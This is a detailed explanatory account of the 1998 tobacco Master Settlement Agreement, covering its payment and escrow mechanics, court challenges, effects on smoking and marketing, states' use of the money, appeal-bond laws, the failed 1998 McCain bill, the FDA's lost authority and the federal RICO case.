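The MSA's widely quoted value of $206 billion is the sum of its scheduled payments through 2025.

| Payment | Base amount through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five initial payments | $12.7 billion |
| Annual payments from 2000, less a deduction for the four states that settled early | $183.2 billion |
| Additional payments from 2008 to 2017, which reward states for their part in the litigation | $8.6 billion |
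| Foundation and enforcement fund | $1.8 billion |

The settlement's annual payment has had a base of $9 billion since 2018 and continues "in perpetuity." The companies divide it according to how many cigarettes each one ships, so a company that gains customers pays more.

An auditor adjusts most base amounts every year for inflation and sales volume. The inflation adjustment raises them by at least 3 percent a year, compounded. The volume adjustment then raises or lowers them depending on whether the original companies ship more or less than a baseline of 475.656 billion cigarettes. If shipments drop below that baseline, the payment falls by 98 percent of the proportional drop. A 20 percent drop, for example, reduces an $8 billion payment by 19.6 percent, to about $6.4 billion. If the companies' combined profits meanwhile rise above a 1996 baseline, they give back about a quarter of the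 increase, up to the size of the reduction.

States therefore lose money when people smoke less, even though reducing smoking was one of their stated aims. Some states tied their budgets more closely to future sales by borrowing against their settlement payments. In 2002 Washington State sold 29.2 percent of its payments from July 2003 onward to its Tobacco Settlement Authority, which issued bonds to pay for the purchase.

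### Why every state passed an escrow statute

A new manufacturer outside the agreement owed nothing to the states, so it could charge less and take customers from the companies that had signed. The states' payments would then shrink without a corresponding fall in smoking. The MSA gave small companies a reason to join quickly. Those that signed within 60 days paid only on sales above their 1998 market share, or above 125 percent of their 1997 share if that was larger, while later signers paid on all their sales. About 40 more companies have joined since 1998, according to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*.

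To deal with manufacturers that did not sign, the negotiators wrote a clause called the *non-participating manufacturer adjustment*. It takes the signatories' 1997 share of the national market, subtracts two percentage points, and compares the result with their share in a later year. Each point lost beyond that allowance, up to 16⅔ points, cuts the annual payments by 3 percent. Beyond 16⅔ points the cut grows more slowly, reaching 100 percent only if the signatories lose the entire market.

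The cut applies only if an economic consulting firm finds that the MSA's burdens were "a significant factor" in the lost share, and only in years when the earliest signatories shipped no more cigarettes than in 1997. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* describes the second condition as a fall in total U.S. cigarette sales, but the clause counts only those companies' shipments.

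A state avoids its share of the cut if it had a "qualifying statute" in force and "diligently enforced" it throughout the previous year. That share then moves to the states that did not meet both conditions.

Suppose the signatories held 99 percent of the market in 1997 and later hold 92 percent. The comparison point is 99 minus 2, or 97, so the loss is 5 points and the cut is 15 percent. If the states' annual payments total $8 billion, the cut comes to $1.2 billion. Pennsylvania's share of the payments is about 5.75 percent, according to the list published by the California Attorney General (1998), so it would expect about $460 million. What Pennsylvania loses depends on what it and the other states have done:

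| Which states enforce a qualifying statute | Pennsylvania's loss |
|---|---|
| No state does | $69 million, or 15 percent |
| Pennsylvania does | Nothing |
| Every state except Pennsylvania does | The full $460 million |

In the last row, the other states' portions of the $1.2 billion reduction move to Pennsylvania until its payment reaches zero. The same happens to any group of states that together hold less than 15 percent of the payments. A state whose legislature did nothing could therefore lose all of its money because the others had protected theirs, so the pressure on each remaining legislature rose as other states acted.

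The agreement includes a model statute for states to enact, which requires every cigarette manufacturer selling in the state either to join the MSA or to put a fixed sum per cigarette into an escrow account. From 2007 the sum is $0.0188482 per cigarette before adjustment for inflation, or about 38 cents a pack. That is close to what the signatories' $9 billion in annual payments would come to per cigarette at the baseline volume. The money stays in the account for 25 years in case the state wins a judgment against the company. The company receives the interest and eventually gets back whatever remains. The stated purpose is to prevent companies from making quick profits and having no assets left when the state sues.

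A company that fails to deposit the money faces a civil penalty of up to the full amount it owes, or three times that amount if it knew it was breaking the law. After a second knowing violation, a court can ban its cigarettes from the state for up to two years.

Legislatures had little room to change the text. A state that passed the model word for word, apart from procedural details, automatically had a qualifying statute, and the companies promised to support that version. The bill also could not have other legislation attached. If a state wrote its own version, the consulting firm would decide whether it fully removed the signatories' cost disadvantage, and nobody could appeal the decision. If a court struck down a state's model statute, the state could still lose up to 65 percent of its payment.

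States openly linked their bills to the settlement. The fiscal note for one Alaska bill stated that the bill "implements a provision" of the MSA and that Alaska would receive $670 million over 25 years under the settlement. All 46 settling states passed escrow statutes, most of them in 1999 or 2000.

The MSA contained the text of the escrow statutes, put states under deadline pressure to enact them, and set a financial penalty for states that did not. It is the clearest example in the tobacco record of a settlement producing statutes. The pressure depended on large annual payments that the states could lose, so a settlement that pays everything at once would not create the same pressure.

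The statutes extended only part of the settlement to companies that had not signed it. A non-signatory that makes its escrow deposits has met its duty under the model statute, and the MSA does not stop it from advertising on billboards or with cartoons. The legislatures protected the payments and the signatories' competitive position but left the marketing limits as contract terms that bind only the signatories.

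The model also had a flaw that let a company withdraw any deposit above the state's own percentage of what the company would have paid nationally under the MSA. Suppose an outsider sold 100 million cigarettes, all in Wisconsin. At the 2007 rate it would deposit about $1.88 million. If it would have owed about the same as a member of the MSA, Wisconsin's 2.07 percent share would be only about $39,000, and the company could withdraw the rest. Companies could therefore avoid most of the escrow by selling in only a few states. Nearly all the states later repealed this refund, although Missouri did not. Many also barred the sale of any brand whose manufacturer had neither joined the MSA nor made its deposits.

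Disputes over enforcement lasted much longer. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not diligently enforced their statutes in 2003. Those states then lost part of their 2014 payments under the clause, about a decade after the lapse.

### Challenges in court

Wholesalers, small manufacturers and smokers soon argued that the MSA was an illegal cartel. A company that raises its prices normally risks losing customers to rivals. Under the MSA, a signatory that won customers from the others took on a larger share of the payments, and the escrow statutes raised costs for outside manufacturers that might have undercut the signatories. The signatories could therefore raise prices together with less fear of competition. An agreement among competitors to do so would ordinarily violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

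A cigarette wholesaler made this argument in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris*. In 2001 the Third Circuit accepted that the complaint described an antitrust violation but dismissed the case. The court treated negotiating a settlement with the states as petitioning the government, which antitrust law protects even if the request would reduce competition. It refused to give the companies the separate immunity that covers conduct directed and supervised by a state, because the states did not supervise cigarette prices.

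Importers in New York challenged the escrow laws themselves and for a time had more success. In 2004 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived their case, *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer*, after a trial judge had dismissed it. At trial, the judge found that the importers had not proved that the laws forced manufacturers to fix prices, and the appeals court upheld the ruling in 2010.

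The other main challenge relied on the Constitution's Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with one another without the consent of Congress. After the Senate refused to pass a national tobacco settlement, 46 states had created a nationwide arrangement of their own. But the U.S. Supreme Court has long read the clause to cover only agreements that increase state power at the expense of the federal government.

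Star Scientific, a small manufacturer that had not joined the MSA, sued Virginia, arguing that the agreement violated the Constitution's Compact Clause. In *Star Scientific v. Beales* (2002), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected the claim. It reasoned that the states had gained bargaining power over cigarette companies but had not reduced Congress's power to regulate tobacco. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion in a Louisiana case, *S&M Brands v. Caldwell* (2010), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2011.

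## What the 1998 settlement changed and what it left alone

The court challenges failed, so the MSA's payments and marketing limits stayed in force. In November 1998 the companies that had signed raised the price of a pack by 45 cents to cover the payments. Most of the MSA's measured effect on smoking came from higher prices.

### Prices and smoking

Cigarette prices rose by more than the settlement cost the companies. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, calculated that the price of a pack rose 73 cents from 1998 to 1999, while the MSA and the four earlier state settlements together cost the companies about 40 cents a pack. Extra coupons and promotions offset only 9 cents of the increase. The companies had little reason to undercut one another, and addicted smokers tend to keep buying when prices rise. From the start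 of 1999 to the end of 2002, $100 invested in tobacco shares grew to $162, while the same amount invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell to $73. Sloan and colleagues concluded that the MSA did "no major harm" to the companies, though they could not tell whether the shares would have risen further without the states' lawsuits.

If the states had demanded a fixed sum instead of a payment per cigarette, shareholders would have borne more of the cost. But cigarettes would have stayed cheaper, and fewer smokers would have had a reason to quit.

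Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), who had advised Massachusetts in its lawsuit, forecast in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* that the MSA would eventually cut smoking by 11 to 13 percent, with nine-tenths of the fall due to higher prices and the rest to antismoking advertisements. They assumed that the marketing limits would have no effect. The restricted kinds of advertising made up less than a tenth of the industry's marketing budget, and companies could move that money to other kinds of marketing. Even on a generous estimate from earlier research, a 10 percent cut in advertising would reduce smoking by only 0.6 percent.

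Cigarette sales fell sharply after the settlement. The largest manufacturers sold 458.6 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 411.3 billion in 1999, a drop of 10.3 percent, according to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). The Department of Agriculture's estimate of national consumption fell by only 6.5 percent, probably in part because some smokers had switched to companies the FTC did not count.

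Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, modeled people's decisions to smoke using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by 5 percent among those in between.

Earlier research implied that the price rise after the settlement would cut smoking in pregnancy by 7 to 21 percent. Levy and Meara's *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking*, which covers about 10 million births between January 1996 and February 2000, found a drop of only about 2 percent, or 0.3 percentage points from a pre-settlement rate of about 13 percent. The drop was twice as large among pregnant teenagers. A 2011 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Did the 1998 Master Settlement Affect Prenatal Smoking?*,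 gives several possible explanations. Women who still smoked in pregnancy by 1998 may have been the hardest to persuade, and earlier studies may have credited price with the effects of other antismoking laws passed at the same time.

The price rose everywhere at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison. They had to measure the change against the earlier trend, which was already downward. Cigarette sales fell 28 percent from their peak in 1981 to 1998.

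After the settlement, taxes and smoke-free laws also discouraged smoking. *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* tracked stores across the country from 2001 to 2011. The share of those stores in places that banned smoking in restaurants and other hospitality businesses rose from 1 to 46 percent. The average price of a pack, adjusted for inflation, rose from $4.46 to $6.15, and federal taxes on it more than doubled. The share of adults who smoked fell from 23.5 to 19.4 percent over the same years. In Minnesota, the price of a pack rose by 76 cents the year after the state's settlement, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. Federal and state taxes later added $3.87, about five times as much.

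According to the American Lung Association, 9.9 percent of American adults smoked in 2024, down from 23.3 percent in 2000. The 1998 price rise cannot by itself explain a decline that long. The MSA may also have contributed indirectly, since *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* argues that the MSA's focus on cigarettes "facilitated and coincided with" the passage of other antismoking policies. The estimates above would not include such an effect.

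### The "truth" campaign and youth smoking

In 2000 the foundation created by the MSA launched a national television campaign called "truth," aimed at people aged 12 to 17. Its advertisements showed risk-taking teenagers presenting facts about how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and obscured their health effects. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites research finding that the campaign kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years and saved more money than it cost. The article also reports that smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 23 percent when the campaign began to 9 percent in 2013. The 23 percent figure dates from after the 1998 price rise, so the comparison misses the initial response to higher prices. The decline also reflects later taxes and smoke-free laws.

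Another study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, followed 18-year-olds from national surveys between 2000 and 2017 and found no lasting effect. Those who had seen more of the advertisements were no less likely to smoke a first cigarette, or to start smoking daily, over the next one or two years. However, nine in ten adults who smoke regularly had tried a cigarette by 18. If the campaign persuaded a 14-year-old never to start, a study of first cigarettes after 18 would not detect it.

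Florida, which had settled separately, is a test of what happens when such advertising stops. Its health department launched a youth campaign, also called "truth," in 1998 with a budget of $78 million. The state cut this to $38.7 million in the 1999–2000 legislative year, later to $7.1 million, and to $1 million in 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign in Florida* compared six telephone surveys, each of 1,800 people aged 12 to 17, and found that smoking rose again among those aged 16 and over after the campaign ended. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but a general decline in smoking cannot explain an increase.

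### Marketing after the billboards came down

The FTC collects the largest companies' spending on advertising and promotion. The figures below are in millions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation.

| Type of marketing | 1998 | 1999 | 2003 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor advertising | 295 | 54 | 33 | 3 |
| Advertising on public transit | 40 | 6 | 0 | Not collected |
| Magazines | 281 | 377 | 156 | 5 |
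| Discounts, coupons, bonus offers and payments to retailers and wholesalers | 5,059 | 6,634 | 14,072 | 7,794 |
| All marketing | 6,733 | 8,238 | 15,146 | 8,010 |

Billboards and transit advertisements disappeared, as the MSA required. The remaining outdoor advertising includes signs on retailers' property, which the FTC has explicitly counted since 2002.

In the first year of the billboard ban, companies spent a third more on magazines. The MSA forbade marketing aimed at people under 18 but did not ban magazine advertising, and this led to a dispute over what counted as a youth magazine. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2009) mentions a controversy over R.J. Reynolds and the readership of Rolling Stone. By 2001, magazine spending had fallen well below its 1998 level, and it almost vanished over the next two decades.

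The much larger change was the move into price discounts, and those paid to retailers and wholesalers made up 85.9 percent of cigarette marketing spending in 2022. Critics of the MSA cite the rise in total spending after 1998 as evidence that the marketing limits failed. Viscusi and Hersch call that measure misleading, since a discount from a much higher price is not advertising in the usual sense. They found that spending on outdoor, transit and in-store advertising, and on giveaways such as lighters, fell significantly after the MSA. Sloan and colleagues excluded coupons and promotions and found that the remaining advertising declined after 1998 at close to the rate projected from the 1990s. The MSA therefore ended particular kinds of advertising, but it is less clear that it sped up the overall decline.

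Discounts also work against the price rise that gave the MSA most of its effect. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculates that discounts and coupons took 81 cents off the average pack in 2022, and argues that they especially harm young people, who are more sensitive to price than adults. The MSA limited free samples and gifts, but it did not stop companies from paying stores to sell their cigarettes more cheaply.

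### Where the money went

The agreement did not specify how states should spend their payments, according to the US Tobacco Atlas' *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, the 46 states received $52.6 billion, including money borrowed against future payments. Viscusi and Hersch report that 3.5 percent of it went to tobacco control. Nearly a third went to health programs of all kinds, and much of the rest covered deficits or general expenses. Tennessee put all its money toward balancing its budget. Kentucky gave half to economic assistance for tobacco farmers. It still assigns half of its payments to agriculture and nothing directly to preventing smoking, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

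The settlements led more states to fund tobacco prevention. Only Arizona, California and Massachusetts had spent state money on it before 1999, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Total state spending reached $749.7 million in fiscal 2002, fell to $456.7 million in 2012, and is $728.6 million in 2026, less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation.

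The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends that the states spend a combined $3.3 billion a year on tobacco prevention. They spend 22 percent of that, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs. The same publication puts prevention's share of states' tobacco revenue at 3.4 percent, but that revenue includes $14.7 billion in taxes as well as $7 billion from settlements. Prevention spending equals about 10 percent of the settlement money alone.

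More generous funding may have reduced smoking in Washington State, but much of the apparent success depends on the starting year. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that the state's program spent 19 cents per resident in 2000, $2.51 in 2001 and $4.81 in 2005. Adult smoking in the state fell by 4.9 percentage points between 2001 and 2005, compared with 1.8 points nationally. Between 2000 and 2005, it fell by 3.1 points in the state and 2.3 points nationally.

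Many states, including Washington, sold bonds against future settlement payments to get the money sooner. Together they raised $16 billion between 2000 and 2005, including $4.2 billion in New York and $2.8 billion in New Jersey. They spent almost all of it on purposes unrelated to smoking or health, such as deficits and construction. Investors would be repaid only if cigarette companies stayed in business and kept selling cigarettes.

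### Appeal bonds and the states' stake in the companies

That dependence affected how states treated other people's lawsuits. A company that appeals a damages verdict normally has to post an *appeal bond*, which guarantees that it can pay if the appeal fails, to stop the winner from collecting in the meantime. The bond usually covers the whole award plus interest, so it can be enormous after a large verdict.

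On March 21, 2003, an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay about $10.1 billion in a class action by smokers who said the company had misrepresented the safety of "light" cigarettes. He set the appeal bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might not be able to make the settlement payment of about $2.5 billion that it owed the states on April 15. California alone stood to lose $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

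The attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to lower the bond to an amount that would protect Illinois consumers without disrupting the settlement payments, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. They wrote that they wanted to protect "innocent third parties," meaning the states and the people who used programs funded by the payments, rather than Philip Morris. They had also threatened to sue the company if it failed to pay.

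Sepic (2003) reported that Mark Peysakhovich of the American Heart Association, who opposed a bill to cap appeal bonds in Illinois, thought Philip Morris's warning looked like "a bluff, intended to blackmail public officials." Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris announced that it would pay the states on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*. An appeals court ruled in July that the bond had to cover the full amount, and Byron restored it to $12 billion in August. The Illinois Supreme Court reduced it again in September, as KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond* reported. The court later overturned the verdict.

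The value of states' tobacco bonds fell by 20 percent during the dispute. California canceled a planned sale, and New York could sell its bonds only after promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue.

Several legislatures passed laws to prevent a repeat. Florida's laws show how the protection expanded, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2009):

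- **2000:** The legislature capped bonds for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million. A Florida trial court then awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of smokers, in a case called *Engle*, and the companies could appeal with a bond worth less than a thousandth of that sum.
- **2003:** After the Illinois verdict, the legislature capped the total bond in any lawsuit against companies in the state's tobacco settlement at $100 million.
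- **2009:** Florida's supreme court had broken up the *Engle* class, leaving about 3,000 individual suits, each of which might need its own bond. The legislature set one cap for all of them together. The April bill proposed $100 million, but the law set $200 million, according to ATRA's *Appeal Bond Reform*, a summary by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits.

California's cap of $150 million applies to companies in the MSA and their affiliates. Its stated purpose is to "secure and protect" the settlement money, according to the state tax agency's guide, *Laws, Regulations and Annotations* (CDTFA, 2024). New Jersey's statute has the same stated purpose.

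Lammi and Hauke (2004), in *State Appeal Bond Reforms Protect Defendants' Due Process Rights*, made a respectable argument for caps on appeal bonds that has nothing to do with state budgets. They argued that bonds on this scale threaten a defendant's right to appeal. A cap for all defendants would meet that concern. California and New Jersey instead limited protection to the companies that paid them, whose opponents in court were often sick smokers. Opponents of Florida's 2009 bill argued that the companies would prolong appeals until plaintiffs ran out of money or died.

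These laws do not prove that states wanted people to keep smoking. States kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors, even though both measures reduce their settlement payments. This is partly because the payments depend on national shipments. If Pennsylvania raises its tax and its residents smoke less, all the states share the loss in settlement payments, while Pennsylvania keeps the tax revenue. Settlement payments also made up less than 1 percent of revenue in almost every state in 2003. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that a tax increase of $1.50 a pack in every state would raise more than $6 billion in its first year, even though 860,300 adults would quit.

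The smoking bans are better evidence that states still cared about health, because bans bring in no money. But a state could lose some sales without much trouble, while the bankruptcy of Philip Morris, which made more than half of the annual payments in 2003, would have hurt every state at once. The states' financial interest was therefore clearest when a lawsuit threatened a company's survival.

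### Nicotine, ingredients and new products

The MSA limited how companies could sell cigarettes but set no standards for the cigarettes themselves. It did not cap nicotine or ban any ingredient. Menthol, a flavoring that makes smoke feel cooler, remained legal, and menthol cigarettes held 36 percent of the market in 2022. The payments also did not reward a less dangerous design. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a new company selling a completely safe cigarette would have to pay the same charge as any other. The FDA gained authority over the product only in 2009.

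The agreement was also written for the products sold in 1998. Its marketing limits cover cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, and the size of its payments depends on cigarettes, so neither applies to nicotine pouches and lozenges that contain no tobacco. Smokeless tobacco manufacturers sold $1.06 billion of these products in 2022, more than twice as much as in 2020, according to the FTC.

When Juul's e-cigarettes became popular with teenagers, states had to bring new cases against the company. By 2024 those cases had produced more than $1.1 billion, but most states still spent far less on prevention than the CDC recommended, according to Tobacco Reporter's *States Shortchange Tobacco Prevention* (2024). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts about 2.25 million young Americans who now use some kind of tobacco product, including more than 1.6 million who use e-cigarettes.

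## How Congress came to pass the Tobacco Control Act of 2009

Two years before the states signed the MSA, the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes under a 1938 law. The tobacco companies sued and eventually won, so the agency had no authority over cigarettes until Congress granted it in 2009. Congress had come close to doing so in 1998, when it considered a bill based on a proposed settlement of the state lawsuits.

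### The FDA's rule of 1996

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA regulate medical devices and drugs, which include any article other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body." For decades the agency had said that the act did not cover ordinary cigarettes. In August 1995 it proposed treating nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. To prove intent, it argued that nicotine's effects were so well known that manufacturers must have foreseen them, that most smokers smoked to get those effects, and that the companies' own research indicated that they designed cigarettes to supply an active dose of nicotine.

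The FDA received more than 700,000 public comments, the most it had ever received on any subject, and issued its final rule on August 28, 1996. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) summarizes the rule's terms. The rule set a national minimum age of 18, required shops to check the identification of anyone under 27, and limited vending machines to places for adults. It also restricted most print advertisements to black text on a white background, banned billboards within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and banned brand names on clothing and at sports events and concerts. It did not require changes to cigarettes. The FDA had found that 82 percent of adult smokers tried their first cigarette before age 18, so it concentrated on keeping children from starting.

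Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers challenged the FDA's tobacco rule in federal court in North Carolina. In April 1997 the judge ruled that the FDA had authority over tobacco and could limit sales to minors, but that the 1938 law did not let it restrict advertising. He suspended most of the rule during the appeals. Only the age limit and the identification checks took effect, according to *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998).

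### The proposed national settlement of June 1997

At that point the companies faced lawsuits from about 40 states, a series of class actions and the prospect of federal regulation. On June 20, 1997, a group of attorneys general and private lawyers announced a deal with them that would resolve all three. The text, reproduced in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997), outlines a federal statute. The negotiators needed a statute because they could not end lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the deal, change the rules for future trials in every state, or give the FDA new powers.

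The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, starting with $10 billion on the day the president signed the law. They would also accept FDA regulation, including the advertising limits that the North Carolina judge had just rejected and several stricter ones, such as bans on all outdoor advertising and on human figures like the Marlboro Man. The FDA could order gradual reductions in nicotine but could not eliminate it for at least twelve years. Before ordering any reduction, the agency would have to find that it would not create significant demand for contraband cigarettes.

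The proposal also required the companies to pay if youth smoking did not fall enough. Daily smoking among people under 18 had to fall by 30 percent within five years, 50 percent within seven and 60 percent within ten. For each percentage point by which it missed a target, the industry would have paid about $80 million, the estimated lifetime profit from the additional young smokers. A fall of only 20 percent by the fifth year, for example, would have cost the companies about $800 million. Payments were capped at $2 billion a year, and a company could recover up to 75 percent of its share by proving that it had obeyed the law and taken all reasonable steps to reduce youth smoking.

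In return, the companies wanted protection from lawsuits:

- Congress would end the state suits and all pending class actions, and would prohibit new ones.
- It would end claims that treated addiction itself as the injury, like those in *Castano*.
- Smokers could still sue one at a time, but could not win punitive damages for anything the companies had done before the law passed.
- The industry's total payout on judgments and settlements in any year could not exceed a third of its annual payment, and any excess would wait for later years.
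- For every dollar a company paid to a successful plaintiff, it could deduct 80 cents from its annual payment.

Once the annual payments reached $15 billion, the yearly limit on damages would have been about $5 billion. A $100 million verdict would have cost the losing company only $20 million, and the other $80 million would have come out of money meant for the states and public health.

The lawyers had also prepared for First Amendment challenges. The companies would sign a national contract and a consent decree with each state, both repeating the advertising limits, and would waive any claim that the limits were unconstitutional. If a court later struck down one of the limits in the statute, the same limit would remain enforceable under the decrees. Companies that refused to sign would escape the advertising limits, but they would have to put 150 percent of their share of most of the annual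 payments into escrow for 35 years. The MSA's escrow statutes are a milder version of this requirement.

### Why the McCain bill failed

Public health leaders disliked the concessions the negotiators had made. Two of the most prominent, former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, told the Senate in July 1997 that Congress should strengthen the proposal and give the industry no special protection from lawsuits. Redhead and Austin-Lane estimated that the payments would add about 62 cents to the price of a pack, while President Bill Clinton and many health groups wanted at least $1.50. After the Minnesota case produced millions of documents, members of Congress became less willing to protect the companies.

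The companies' agreement still mattered because of the advertising limits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998) summarizes the testimony. Senator Orrin Hatch said the limits would violate the First Amendment unless the companies consented. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general, said the protection from lawsuits was needed to get that consent. Richard Daynard, a law professor, replied that Congress could impose the limits without anyone's permission, which, if true, meant that Congress had no reason to offer the companies anything.

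Senator John McCain's bill kept the outline of the June 1997 deal but sharply raised the payments, to $516 billion over 25 years, and roughly doubled the penalties for missing the youth smoking targets. It also dropped the ban on class actions and raised the limit on damages to $8 billion a year. The Commerce Committee approved the bill 19 to 1 on April 1, 1998.

The companies then withdrew their support, saying the bill would bankrupt them, and spent about $50 million on advertisements calling it a tax increase, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*. That was five times the cost of the well-known campaign against Clinton's health care plan. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reported that the companies' advertisements overwhelmed those of the American Cancer Society and its allies.

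Over four weeks of debate, senators also added a tax cut for married couples, money for the war on drugs, and limits on lawyers' fees to the bill. It already contained two competing plans for tobacco farmers, one that kept the federal price support program and one that abolished it. Conservatives objected to the cost, and health groups objected that the additions took money away from preventing smoking.

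Even the protection from lawsuits was in doubt. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443* (1998) records that on May 21 senators voted 61 to 37 against setting aside an amendment on the companies' liability. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the bill no longer limited liability by the end, although Redhead and Austin-Lane still listed the $8 billion cap in August. Either way, the companies had no reason to support the bill again.

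On June 17, 1998, supporters won 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed. The Senate then voted 53 to 46 against waiving its budget rules for the bill, which sent it back to committee, according to California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* found that senators who consistently opposed the bill had received far more money from the industry than those who supported it. The link does not prove that money changed votes, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

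A majority of the Senate therefore favored regulation in 1998, but it was smaller than Senate rules required. The bill's supporters also had to settle, in the same vote, who would get the money, what would happen to farmers, and how far smokers could sue. Five months later, the MSA settled the states' payments but left out the FDA.

### *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*

In August 1998, two months after the bill failed, the Fourth Circuit reversed the North Carolina judge and ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. The companies therefore had much less to fear from federal regulation when they negotiated the MSA than they had in 1997. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the Fourth Circuit's ruling 5–4 on March 21, 2000.

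Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, did not dispute that smoking was a grave public health problem. But she reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA's own findings would require it to take them off the market. The 1938 law requires the agency to make sure that the drugs and devices it regulates are safe for their intended use. The FDA had found that cigarettes killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so no instructions on the label could make them safe, and no manufacturer could prove that they were.

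Congress, however, had clearly decided that cigarettes should stay on sale. It had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, including the warning-label acts, all on the assumption that sales would continue. Because the 1938 law would force a ban and the later laws ruled one out, the Court concluded that Congress had never meant the FDA to regulate tobacco. O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have given an agency a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so plainly.

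The FDA had answered that keeping cigarettes legal but restricted was the safest choice, because under a ban millions of addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and a black market might sell them something worse. The majority held that the law did not allow the agency to weigh safety in this way. The four dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, thought that nicotine met the definition of a drug and that the FDA could choose a remedy short of a ban.

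The label laws had already blocked many smokers' claims about advertising, and now they helped keep the FDA from regulating tobacco. But the Court had interpreted a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could give the FDA that authority by passing a new law.

### The federal racketeering case

In September 1999, ten months after the MSA, the Justice Department sued the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress wrote this 1970 law mainly to fight organized crime, but it also applies to businesses that together commit a pattern of fraud. The government accused the companies of conspiring for about fifty years to deceive the public about smoking. It asked the court to make them give up $280 billion in profits from the fraud.

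In February 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled out that payment by two votes to one. In civil cases, RICO lets judges issue orders to "prevent and restrain" violations. The majority read those words as covering only future violations, and saw taking back past profits as a remedy for past ones. The dissenting judge thought the prospect of losing the profits would also deter further fraud. The ruling removed the government's largest demand while the trial was still under way.

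After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on August 17, 2006, that the companies had violated RICO. Her 1,683-page opinion contained more than 4,000 findings of fact. She found that the companies had lied about the dangers of smoking and secondhand smoke, had denied that nicotine was addictive while designing cigarettes to deliver enough of it to sustain addiction, and had promoted "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. She also found that they had marketed to people under 21 to recruit "replacement smokers," as Moses notes.

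Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light," "low tar" and "mild." They also had to make their documents public, give the government detailed marketing data, and publish corrective statements on the subjects they had deceived the public about. She decided that the 2005 ruling barred her from making them pay for a national program to help smokers quit, because that too would be a remedy for past conduct.

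The companies delayed even these orders by appealing. The appeals court suspended the orders during its review, upheld most of them in May 2009, and then heard further appeals about the wording of the corrective statements. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after Kessler ordered them. Signs in about 220,000 shops followed in 2023, by which time many of the people misled by the "light" advertisements had died or quit smoking.

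The judgment nevertheless went beyond anything the states had obtained on this subject. It made the companies stop, without their consent, a deception that the MSA had left largely alone. But it bound only the defendants, and Kessler had no power to limit nicotine, review new products or make the companies fund an agency to oversee them. She could forbid fraud, but companies could still legally sell a cigarette if they did so honestly, whatever it contained.

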